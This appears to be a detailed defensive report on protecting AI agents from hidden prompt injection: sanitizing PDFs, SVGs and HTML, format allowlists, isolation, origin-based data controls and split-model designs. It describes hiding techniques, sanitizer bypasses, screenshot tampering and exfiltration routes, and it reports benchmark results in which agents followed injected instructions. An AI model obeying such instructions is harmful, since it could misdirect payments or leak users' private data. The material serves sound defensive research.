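Rasterizing an SVG removes metadata just as thoroughly, but it makes some tasks impossible. A coding agent can't change a logo's colour in the source if it has only a picture. A developer could instead delete the SVG's title, description, metadata and comments and keep the drawing commands. Any text drawn in the background colour would remain, because drawing commands produce that text too.

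### Rebuilding a PDF

A program can remove the white line by drawing each page of the invoice as a picture and making a new PDF from the pictures. This also works against the 14 of Liu and Ming's 25 kinds of PDF that contain no hidden text. Those use false font tables, replacement text or a scrambled order, so deleting invisible text doesn't fix them.

Liu and Ming didn't test rebuilt PDFs. The closest comparison is between Gemini's web chat, which apparently reads short PDFs as page images, and Gemini's API. The web chat let through none of the 25 kinds of hidden instruction, while the API let through 12. The products may differ in other ways that affect the result, but this is still the best available evidence that discarding the text layer blocks hidden instructions.

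The new PDF has no links, form fields or extractable text, and a digital signature on the original doesn't cover it. If the company sends it to a service that passes on only extracted text, as Amazon's Converse API does by default, the model may receive an empty document. OCR can add a new text layer, but a misread digit in the bank account number could send the payment to the wrong place even without an attacker. The process is also slow, taking over 20 seconds on average to draw and read an academic paper in Liu and Ming's test. At that rate, 100,000 papers would take at least 23 days on the same machine.

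Some services remove only some hidden text. When Liu and Ming used GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure cloud instead of OpenAI's own API, four fewer kinds of hidden instruction got through. Three of the four hide text by placing it off the page, making it tiny or giving it zero height. The line of white text would still have reached the model.

### Deciding what is visible

Deleting everything on a web page that a person can't see is harder than it sounds. Khodayari and colleagues had to use a different check for each way of hiding text, and most of the checks required loading the page in a browser. The table shows how often they found the main methods among the 2,703 hidden instructions in ordinary HTML elements. Many instructions used several methods at once.

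| Hiding method | Instructions | What a cleaner has to work out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text close to the background colour | 2,397 | Both colours, after applying all the style rules |
| Text behind another element | 1,860 | Which element is on top at that point |
| Text outside the visible window | 1,802 | Where the element is, for a particular window size |
| Tiny text | 1,358 | The final font size |
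| Element at most one pixel wide or high | 851 | The element's size after layout |
| Element not displayed | 281 | Whether the styling switches it off |
| Clipped text | 108 | Which part of the element the browser paints |

Deleting undisplayed elements, the most common advice, would have removed about one in ten of these instructions. Murray argues that attackers will keep finding new hiding methods, so a defence shouldn't depend on a list of known ones.

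Even a single hiding method can be hard to check for. Suppose the supplier makes a paragraph invisible by putting it inside a box with an opacity of 0. The paragraph's own opacity in the browser is still 1, meaning solid, so a program has to check every box around the text. *The Cognitive Firewall* describes a filter that would miss this paragraph because it checks only the element directly around each piece of text.

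That filter is the first of three layers. Used alone, it stopped 89 of 677 attacks and let 86.9% through. The rate is high partly because the filter was designed to catch visual hiding, which only about 240 of the attacks used. Even if all 89 stopped attacks were among those 240, the filter caught only 37% of them.

Window size affects which elements are visible, because web pages rearrange themselves to fit. A menu may be visible in the user's wide window but collapsed in the sanitizer's narrow one. Most of a long page is also outside the window until someone scrolls. The agent software in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) drops elements that are off-screen, undisplayed or covered, on the grounds that the agent can't usefully act on them. This works if the agent can scroll and read the page again, but a sanitizer that applied the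 same rule only once would lose everything below the first screen. *The Cognitive Firewall* avoids this by exempting text further down the page from removal, along with ARIA labels, but an attacker who knows about these exemptions can put the instruction in either place.

A cleaner that deletes covered text could delete an article, because a cookie notice may cover it for the first few seconds. A script can add an instruction after the cleaner has finished, like the delayed text on the scam page Unit 42 described. A site can also show an automated browser a different page from the one a person would see. To rule that out, Khodayari and colleagues reloaded pages in an ordinary browser and checked them by hand, but a company can't do that for every page an agent opens.

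A sanitizer may parse a page differently from the browser. SonarSource's *mXSS Explained* points out that scripting is normally off in the sanitizer but on in the browser. HTML's `<noscript>` element holds content to display only when scripting is off. The sanitizer would therefore treat an instruction inside it as visible and keep it, but a person viewing the page in a browser would not see it.

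*Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (2024) tested 11 server-side HTML sanitizers for differences between their parsing and the browser's. The researchers generated hard-to-parse markup and automatically bypassed nine of the sanitizers. All 11 also removed some harmless content. The attacks used scripts rather than instructions to a model, but removing either depends on parsing the page as the browser does. The obvious remedy is to check visibility in the agent's own browser as the agent reads the page.

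### Sanitizers built to stop scripts

Websites have cleaned HTML for years, mainly to prevent *cross-site scripting*, in which someone posts content that runs a program in another visitor's browser. Cure53's *DOMPurify*, a popular open-source tool for this, removes scripts and attributes that run code. It isn't designed to remove English sentences, because they can't run in a browser.

By default, DOMPurify allows SVG, ARIA labels and the CSS that makes text transparent. Verma and Yadav list transparent text among the carriers that routinely get past common sanitizing. According to its source code, DOMPurify normally keeps the text inside an unrecognised element when it deletes the element. Khodayari and colleagues found a few instructions in invented elements, and DOMPurify would remove those tags but leave the instructions as ordinary text.

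Sanitizing removes some instructions by accident. Websites usually put structured data for search engines inside script elements, which DOMPurify deletes along with their contents. That would remove the structured-data instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found, but not the larger number in HTTP headers, because HTML sanitizers don't receive the headers.

Developers can make DOMPurify stricter by forbidding ARIA labels and styling, or by allowing only HTML, which deletes any SVG in the page and its text. They also have to check that DOMPurify is running properly. In an unsupported browser, it returns the page unchanged. On a server, it needs other software to build the DOM, and Cure53 warns that some of that software makes DOMPurify unsafe.

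*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) provides the best before-and-after measurement. It tested systems that search a collection of web pages and give a model the best matches along with the user's question. The 6,200 pages imitate social media posts and use five carriers. The defences included sanitizing with DOMPurify and *Unicode normalization*, which removes invisible characters and replaces many look-alike letters with ordinary ones. The last column shows the results when the model must also cite a passage for every sentence of its answer.

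| Carrier | No defence | Sanitizing | Normalization | Both, plus citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden text | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alt text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |

Sanitizing cut the attack success rate by more than half for the first three carriers and barely changed it for the other two. The ARIA result fits DOMPurify's defaults, which allow those labels. Those defaults would also have kept the hidden text, so Guo and Wei must have added stricter rules to get the drop there. They don't list these rules, which makes the result hard to reproduce.

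About half of the instructions in the benchmark were visible, and a cleaner that preserves visible text should not remove them. This probably explains many of the attacks that still worked after sanitizing. Of the attacks that succeeded despite the defences, 49% used visible commands in the body of the page. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests agents against pop-ups that anyone can see, so deleting hidden elements doesn't help there either.

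On 2,350 real web pages with planted instructions, sanitizing reduced the attack success rate from 22.7% to 12.0%, and from 28.9% to 15.8% when the attackers adapted their wording. Sanitizing added about 31 milliseconds to a query that took a second, and sanitizing plus normalization lowered the share of questions the system could answer by around two percentage points. However, these systems only answered questions, and an agent that has to click buttons would depend much more on the markup that a sanitizer removes.

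The benchmark also includes about 200 documents that test PDF text layers and SVG titles and descriptions, but Guo and Wei give no separate results for them. They also don't test comments separately, or labels that contradict the visible text. Promptfoo's *AI Browser Indirect Injection* (2025) recommends stripping comments, hidden elements and suspicious ARIA text, but doesn't compare results before and after stripping them.

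*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) studies attacks that imitate the punctuation separating one piece of data from the next. To stop them, a sanitizer has to strip many kinds of characters, including ones that web addresses and file paths need. The paper reports that this made attacks less successful but badly disrupted the agent's ordinary work.

### What agents lose without labels

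Default sanitizing leaves ARIA labels in place, so a developer might decide to delete them all. This would help with a button that reads "Approve payment", because the agent would use the visible words instead. But many buttons contain only an icon, and without a label the agent may have no text to identify them.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) includes an accessibility tree from a discussion site where a button gets the name "Upvote" from its tooltip. Without the tooltip, the agent would have to guess the unnamed button's purpose from its position or from names in the site's code. The same thing happens when a sanitizer deletes the title of an SVG icon or a hidden element that labels a visible button.

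Agents can fall back on screenshots, but then they must guess where to click. The raw DOM contains the same elements as the accessibility tree, but *Building Browser Agents* warns that using it quickly becomes impractical on realistic sites. Nobody seems to have measured how many more tasks an agent fails when a sanitizer removes a page's labels. Nitu and colleagues' experiment with banner advertisements suggests the effect could be large.

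Deleting alt text and labels removes content that the site's author wrote for blind visitors. They lose that content if the company gives them the cleaned copy of the page, or if they rely on the agent to read the page for them. Cleaning only the agent's copy doesn't affect blind people who visit the site themselves.

A more careful cleaner would drop only the labels that contradict the visible words, though it couldn't check icons, which have no words to compare. The accessibility rule that a label must contain the visible words would catch the false "Download PDF" label, but an attacker could get past it by writing "Approve payment" and adding an instruction after it. Requiring an exact match would prevent this, but would also delete useful labels such as "Approve payment for invoice 204".

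Another option is to write new labels. *Spatial Organization Is Accessibility Structure* (2026) describes a screen-reading system for mobile apps that keeps clear labels and uses a model to replace poor ones. For an icon labelled only "button", the model looks at nearby elements and might produce "Open shopping cart". This could restore the names that a sanitizer removed. But on a hostile page the attacker also controls the nearby elements, so the new label could be as false as the old one, and the model could read an injected instruction while writing it.

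### How cleaning can help the attacker

The worst kind of cleaning removes the signs that text was hidden but keeps the text, as flattening a page to plain text does. In Khodayari and colleagues' tests, models obeyed injected instructions about three and a half times as often in plain text as in HTML. The choice of what to remove can also be arbitrary. Saxton's text extractor dropped alt text that a blind user would need but kept a block that wasn't displayed.

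PDFs have the same problem. *CrackedPDFs* warns that if a filter runs after the software has discarded the PDF's structure, the evidence showing why a sentence is suspicious may be gone. A company should therefore check whether text is visible before flattening the file.

A security product can make this mistake too. To save time and tokens, the first layer of *The Cognitive Firewall* shrinks a page by about 60%, stripping tags and attributes classified as non-essential, before sending it to the model in the second layer. If the first layer misses a hidden sentence, the second layer has fewer clues that anything is wrong with it. Stripping tags can also reassemble an instruction that was split across elements. When each element held one letter, the first layer caught none of the instructions. The second layer, which worked on the reassembled text, caught 93%, but a simpler system might have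 no second layer.

Link addresses are another useful clue. One pop-up in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* looks like an invitation to sign in, but the HTML shows that its button downloads malware. An agent that receives only the visible words can't see this.

Deleting every ToUnicode table from a PDF in case one is false can create new mismatches between the displayed text and the extracted text. Eight of Liu and Ming's 25 kinds of mismatch involve fonts with missing or incomplete data, where the extractor has to infer which character each code represents and can infer the wrong one. Many legitimate PDFs also need the table for their text to be extracted correctly.

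Finally, other software can undo the cleaning. Cure53 warns developers that changing the HTML after sanitizing it may make the sanitizing useless. Similarly, if a company deletes the hidden white line from the invoice but another program fetches the original file to summarize it, that program still receives the hidden line.

### What a format allowlist checks

A *format allowlist* accepts only named file types, so it removes whole files rather than parts of them. Checking only the extension or the declared type (a label such as "image/png" that arrives with the file) is weak, because the sender can choose both. The content is harder to fake, but checking only the first few bytes isn't enough, because Word files and ordinary ZIP archives begin the same way, and a single file, called a polyglot, can be valid as two types.

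The most reliable way to check a file's content is to decode the whole file as the expected type and write a new one. For an image, this means re-encoding it.

OpenAI's list of accepted files, which gives extensions and declared types, includes XML but not SVG. An SVG is an XML file, so if the supplier's SVG had a name ending in ".xml", it would fit the list, and the model could receive its source as text, including the hidden description. OpenAI's guide doesn't say whether the API would recognise the file as an SVG. A developer who wants to keep SVG out has to check XML files for it too.

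An allowlist is still useful for blocking formats that nobody needs. OpenAI accepts dozens of extensions, including calendar files, subtitles and several old Office formats, and the parser for each may extract something a person wouldn't see. A company that handles only invoices could refuse nearly all of them and test its one remaining extractor thoroughly. OpenAI's Chat Completions interface already accepts only PDFs as document files, but all 25 of Liu and Ming's attacks use PDFs.

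Permitted files can also contain other formats:

| Permitted file | What it can contain |
| --- | --- |
| PDF | Images, fonts, annotations and attached files |
| Word, Excel or PowerPoint | A ZIP archive of XML files, images and sometimes other documents |
| Email | HTML and attachments of any type |
| Web page | SVG code, scripts and links to images |

A rule that checks only the outer file would accept an email and everything attached to it. To apply the rule effectively, the software has to unpack each file and check the contents too. OpenAI's API has a similar effect on Word files because it leaves out embedded images. That would stop an instruction written in an image, but converting the file to PDF to keep its charts also keeps the images.

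A browsing agent can't exclude HTML, because web pages are written in it. Its developer could stop it from downloading other file types, but this wouldn't block SVG code inside a page, because that code isn't a separate file. Removing it requires a sanitizer, which also removes icon names.

There doesn't seem to be a published comparison of attack success with and without a format allowlist. Most successful attacks that researchers have demonstrated used PDFs, web pages or common image formats, which few companies could refuse, so an allowlist would probably reduce overall attack success only slightly.

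## Does it help to isolate rendering or the browser session?

A company can also leave the supplier's invoice unchanged and control where software opens it, or what the assistant can do after reading it. People call at least three such measures "isolation", and they have very different effects on a hidden instruction.

| Measure | What it does | What happens to the white line |
| --- | --- | --- |
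| Sandbox | Opens the file where malicious code can't damage other systems | Reaches the model, because it isn't code |
| Rendering isolation | Opens the file or page in a separate environment and passes on only its picture | Disappears |
| Session isolation | Runs the agent's browser without the user's logins, files or other sites' data | Reaches the model, but an agent that obeys it can do less harm |

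### Why a sandbox lets the instruction through

A malicious PDF can exploit a bug in the program that opens it and run the attacker's code on the clerk's computer. Security teams therefore open suspicious files in a sandbox, such as a disposable virtual machine. A sandbox doesn't stop the white line, because the line doesn't depend on a bug. The extractor in the sandbox reads the invoice as designed and returns the white line along with the total, and the company can't block that output without losing the invoice.

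*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to protect browsing agents, treats sandboxing as a defence against attacks that compromise the browser or the website rather than attacks that mislead the agent.

Agents still need sandboxes. According to Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026), many browsers with built-in agents run on versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security patches. A hidden instruction could send one of them to a page that exploits an unpatched bug. A company can also run the agent itself in a sandbox that contains no passwords or private files, so that an attacker can steal little even if the model obeys a hidden instruction.

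### What gets into the picture

If the company opens the supplier's portal in a separate browser and gives the model only a screenshot, this removes comments, labels, metadata and undisplayed text, as rasterizing a file does. Visible text, faint text and text that appears when the image is scaled down can still reach the model.

An attacker may also be able to change a screenshot before it reaches the model. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) tested this on Android agents. Four of them saved screenshots on the phone under predictable file names, and tampering with those files succeeded in at least 19 of 20 trials on each agent. The attack failed on a fifth agent, MobA, which streams its screenshots to another computer without saving them on the phone.

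The page can also change after the agent takes its screenshot. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026), researchers activated a transparent layer over a checkout page one second after the screenshot. The agent reported clicking "Place Order", but the layer caught the click and sent the form to the attacker's address. Screenshots from before and after the change were identical, so a second screenshot wouldn't have revealed the layer. The attacker needs a way to alter the live page, such as a compromised browser extension.

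### Attacks on agents that use screenshots

*Mind the Web* (2025) points out that instructions in visible comments and reviews can work on agents that read page structure, screenshots or both. *VPI-Bench* (2025) tested such attacks on five platforms. Claude Sonnet 3.7, operating a whole computer through screenshots, carried out the attacker's task in 32% of trials on Amazon and 17% on the BBC. The older Sonnet 3.5 did so in 4% of trials on Amazon and none on the BBC. Agents built for browsers attempted the task almost every time on both sites, but they ran on different software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of screenshots.

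Instructions that people miss can also work on agents. In *When Agents See Differently*, researchers acting as a dishonest app maker put a decoy button where the phone's camera covers the screen and added text only 12 colour steps (out of 255) from its background. AppAgent, which works only from screenshots, clicked the decoy in 56% to 84% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of task. None of the study's 195 participants noticed the faint text until the researchers told them where to look.

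Agents that read only the accessibility text clicked a decoy in 33% to 98% of tasks. The researchers attacked those agents with altered labels and tiny buttons, so the rates can't settle whether text or pictures are safer. Still, the results show that switching to pictures isn't enough if the attacker knows about the switch.

### Changing only the input

A fairer comparison keeps the agent and the attack the same and changes only what the agent receives. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) comes close to this, testing seven agent set-ups with screenshots alone and with screenshots plus the accessibility tree. Its 864 tests used copies of a file-sharing site, a forum and a chat service, where visible text contained instructions to do something harmful, such as deleting a file on the user's computer. An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs. The table shows five of the seven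 set-ups.

| Agent | Attack success, screenshot only | Attack success, with tree | User's task completed, screenshot only | User's task completed, with tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 54.2% | 80.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.3% | 33.5% | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 42.9% | 38.7% | 96.2% | 84.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 31.2% | 16.4% | 77.2% | 66.7% |
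| OpenAI's Operator | 7.6% | 8.5% | 76.8% | 60.6% |

Adding the tree reduced attack success in six of the seven set-ups. The researchers suggest that agents recognise an injection more easily when it appears as text. The agents also completed fewer of their users' tasks with the tree, so some attacks may have failed because the agents were less capable. But the share of tests in which GPT-4o attempted the attacker's task also fell, from 92% to 79%, so reduced capability probably isn't the whole explanation.

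An agent can look safe because it lacks the skill to follow an attack. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (2024), a pop-up that didn't include its coordinates worked on screenshot agents in only 11.3% of trials, because the agents had trouble locating it.

Two smaller comparisons gave slightly different results. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on a calendar site and found no real difference: attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 trials with the tree alone and 11 of 105 with a screenshot added. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested GLM-4.5V on "dark patterns", page designs that manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. These worked in 45% of cases with the tree and 65% with a screenshot whose elements were marked. Dark patterns often depend on how a page looks, so this result is probably weak evidence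 about injected instructions.

None of these studies compares how the same agent responds to the same hidden instruction when it reads the page's structure and when it sees only a screenshot. Using only a screenshot would almost certainly protect the agent from undisplayed text, because the screenshot leaves that text out. The evidence gives no reason to think a screenshot is safer when the text is visible.

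### What agents lose with only a picture

*Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared inputs on ordinary tasks without attacks, keeping the model and surrounding software the same. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest model tested. "Both" means a screenshot with numbered elements and a text list of those elements.

| Task set | Input | Tasks completed | Tokens per task | Seconds per task |
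| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classified ads | Tree | 17.4% | 63,000 | 115 |
| | Screenshot | 25.0% | 58,300 | 126 |
| | Both | 27.2% | 67,000 | 107 |
| Forum, VisualWebArena tasks | Tree | 14.3% | 93,300 | 572 |
| | Screenshot | 7.4% | 88,900 | 450 |
| | Both | 14.8% | 103,000 | 461 |
| Forum, WebArena tasks | Tree | 26.9% | 68,600 | 284 |
| | Screenshot | 19.2% | 77,800 | 338 |
| | Both | 22.1% | 84,900 | 272 |

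The agent did better with screenshots alone than with the tree on classified ads, but worse on both sets of forum tasks. Wei and colleagues say a difference smaller than about four percentage points could be noise from rerunning the agent, and all three gaps are larger than that. The times are weaker evidence about the effect of the input, because this model accounted for only 22% to 28% of the time for each step. The browser and the test websites took up most of the rest.

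These success rates are low, and stronger models may lose more when a developer removes the page's structure. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 330 office tasks. GPT-5.1 completed 55.8% with the accessibility tree, 59.7% with the tree and a screenshot, and 73.3% with HTML that included layout information. HTML took about 57,000 tokens per step, compared with 6,700 for the tree. The study didn't test screenshots alone, but adding one to the tree gave GPT-5.1 only a small part of the improvement it got from HTML.

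Screenshots can take fewer tokens than text. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, cites one system that used about 1,200 tokens per step with only screenshots, while comparable text agents used 4,000 to 6,000. But agents that rely on screenshots are more fragile when a site changes its design. In *TimeWarp* (2026), one Qwen model's success rate varied by about 8 percentage points across versions of the same sites when it read HTML or the accessibility tree, and by 18.8 points when it used marked screenshots.

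A company that only needs to read invoices can probably accept these drawbacks if it checks the account numbers. They are harder to justify for a general browsing agent, which would still be exposed to the visible comments on every page it reads.

### What a misled agent can reach

Trail of Bits starts from the assumption that some instructions will get through, and asks where data can travel afterwards. Its analysis divides a browser with a built-in agent into four *trust zones*:

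- **Chat context:** the conversation and the agent's working memory.
- **Third-party servers:** mainly the company that runs the model.
- **Browsing origins:** the websites the user visits, each with its own private data.
- **External network:** the rest of the internet, including attackers' sites and files.

Every tool the agent uses moves data between zones. The firm names four classes of violation, which the table applies to the clerk's agent.

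| Violation | What moves | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| INJECTION | Untrusted content enters the chat | The agent reads the invoice's white line |
| CTX_IN ("context in") | Private data from a site enters the chat | The agent opens the company's bank page and reads the balance |
| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | The chat changes something on a site or in the browser | The agent logs the clerk in to an account that the attacker owns |
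| CTX_OUT ("context out") | Data from the chat leaves in a request | The agent opens a web address that contains the balance |

INJECTION alone can only make the agent say false things, such as one agent's claim in a demonstration that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. Adding CTX_OUT lets the attacker steal whatever is already in the conversation, and adding CTX_IN as well lets the attacker fetch private data first. The combination of all three worked because the browsers automatically reused the user's login cookies for the agent's requests. Brave's attack on Opera Neon fits the same pattern.

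The firm leaves the products unnamed because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure. It also gives no success rates, so its analysis is evidence of which routes exist but not of how often attackers can use them.

### Why the same-origin policy doesn't stop the agent

Browsers already keep websites apart with the *same-origin policy*. An origin is the combination of a web address's scheme (such as https), host name and port. A script on the supplier's portal can't read the clerk's bank page, because the two pages have different origins.

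The rule restricts scripts but not users. The clerk can read a number on the bank's site and type it into the portal. An agent with the clerk's logins does the same, keeping the number in its context as it moves between the sites. The browser doesn't block this because no script on either site has read the other.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how often attackers can exploit this. In each trial, an agent handled private data on one page, such as an airline booking or an email, then visited a second page where the attacker had written an instruction to copy the data there. A trial counted as a success only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted. The attack succeeded in 99 of 150 trials against ChatGPT Atlas and in 92 of 150 against Perplexity's Comet running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

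Data sometimes crossed between sites without an attacker. When one page contained another site's page in a frame and the user asked for a summary in a text box, the agent copied the framed site's data every time. It didn't do this when it visited the two pages separately.

Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of the origins whose content has entered the chat, counting each attached file as its own origin. The agent could send requests anywhere if the list were empty, only to the listed origin if there were one, and nowhere if there were two or more.

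This would stop the agent from sending the clerk's bank balance to the attacker, but it would also stop the agent from reading an attached invoice and then paying it on the bank's site. Zverev and colleagues object that many legitimate tasks must move data between sites, including 22 of the 56 everyday tasks in their benchmark. They add that an attacker can steal data within one site, for instance by having the agent post private account details in a public comment. The proposed rule would allow one of Trail of Bits' own attacks, which began with an Instagram message, to send the stolen data back through Instagram's chat.

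Wang and colleagues' system, SOPGuard, is less strict. It labels data with the origin it came from and asks the user before the agent writes that data to a different origin. SOPGuard eliminated violations on their benchmark and increased running time by 2% to 6%, but it depends on the user giving the right answer.

### Logged-out browsing and narrower tools

For quick protection, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies, history or stored data. The Opera Neon attack would have failed there, because the agent couldn't have opened the user's account page. But the agent could still report the wrong bank account or leak anything the user had typed into the chat.

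People want agents to use their accounts, but an isolated browser doesn't have the user's logins, so the clerk's agent can't fetch an invoice from a portal that requires one. Trail of Bits suggests asking the user to log in again inside the isolated browser when a task needs it. If the clerk logs in only to the portal, the agent can't reach the bank account, but an instruction on the portal can still make the agent misuse the portal.

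Limiting the agent to a list of allowed sites can easily leave gaps through which data leaks. Trail of Bits got around one such list by having the agent look up a made-up address under an allowed domain, with the stolen data in the name. The lookup exposed the data even though no such page existed. The firm also leaked data through Google searches, using rare search terms that an attacker can monitor.

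Developers can also replace a general browsing tool with narrow ones, such as a tool that only reads Gmail. A hidden instruction could then trigger fewer actions. However, a company might need dozens of tools, and an agent couldn't use any site that lacked one.

Giving the agent a narrower job can help a lot. *RedTeamCUA* compared agents that found instructions online and carried them out with agents that only found them. Attack success fell from 47% to 0% for the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 67% to 37% for GPT-4o. But the user then has to do work that the agent was meant to do.

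### Asking the user first

An agent can ask for confirmation before it pays, deletes or sends something. *RedTeamCUA* tested Operator with its built-in checks and again with a simulated user who approved everything. Attacks succeeded in 7.6% of tests with the checks and 30.9% with the simulated user. In a harder set of 50 tests, where the agent had to navigate to the injected text on its own, the figures were 10% and 42%.

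Most of that improvement may have come from Operator's injection detector rather than from confirming actions. In the harder set, the detector stopped the agent in 30 tests, while ordinary permission requests stopped the attack in only three. The detector may have fired before the agent could ask permission, so the two numbers don't measure what each check could do alone.

The obvious weakness is that people get used to clicking "yes". The simulated user shows the extreme case. In the other condition, the researchers assumed that the user would always block an attack. A real clerk would fall somewhere between the two.

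Trail of Bits also suggests showing the user the exact text the model will receive, which would reveal the white line. The firm admits people are unlikely to read long documents carefully, and warns that the preview could become "security theater".

### Keeping untrusted text away from the model that acts

A more ambitious approach uses two models, one that plans and acts but never reads untrusted content, and another that reads that content but has no tools. Trail of Bits recommends this as a long-term solution and describes CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that also tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.

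Zverev and colleagues adapted the idea to browsers. Their system, SPIDES, works as follows:

1. The user lists the websites they trust. The operators of those sites label each part of a page as trusted or untrusted, and say who may receive any private data in it. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted.
2. Before the acting model reads a page, SPIDES replaces untrusted and private parts with numbered placeholders.
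3. The acting model can ask the model without tools to process a placeholder's contents. The answer goes into a new placeholder.
4. The acting model can also choose to read a placeholder. If its contents are untrusted, SPIDES then asks the user before the model clicks or submits anything on a trusted site.

The researchers tested SPIDES on 28 connected websites with 56 attacks and five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker could dictate a model's output whenever it read untrusted content. No attacks succeeded against SPIDES, compared with 53% to 73% against SOPGuard. An earlier system, UCM, which hides untrusted text but doesn't track how the reading model's answers are used, let through 5% to 7%. These rates measure how well the software holds up when a model is completely fooled, not how often that happens.

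SPIDES completed 67% to 86% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model. It required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. With Claude Opus 5.5, SPIDES completed more tasks than an unprotected agent. Hiding login details from the acting model avoided some refusals by the provider's safety filters.

The main difficulty is that websites don't currently provide the labels. If a trusted site doesn't label its comments, SPIDES treats them as trusted and passes any attacker's text in them straight to the acting model. Zverev and colleagues argue that labelling wouldn't be much work, because it resembles the accessibility information that sites already supply. But many sites get their accessibility markup wrong, and they may make similar mistakes with these labels.

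Separating the models also can't ensure that the invoice data is correct. If the white line gives a different bank account, the model without tools may extract that number and put it in a placeholder, and the acting model may enter it in the bank's payment form without reading it. SPIDES would ask the clerk to approve the payment because the number came from an untrusted file. The clerk would then have to compare that number with the one on the visible invoice.
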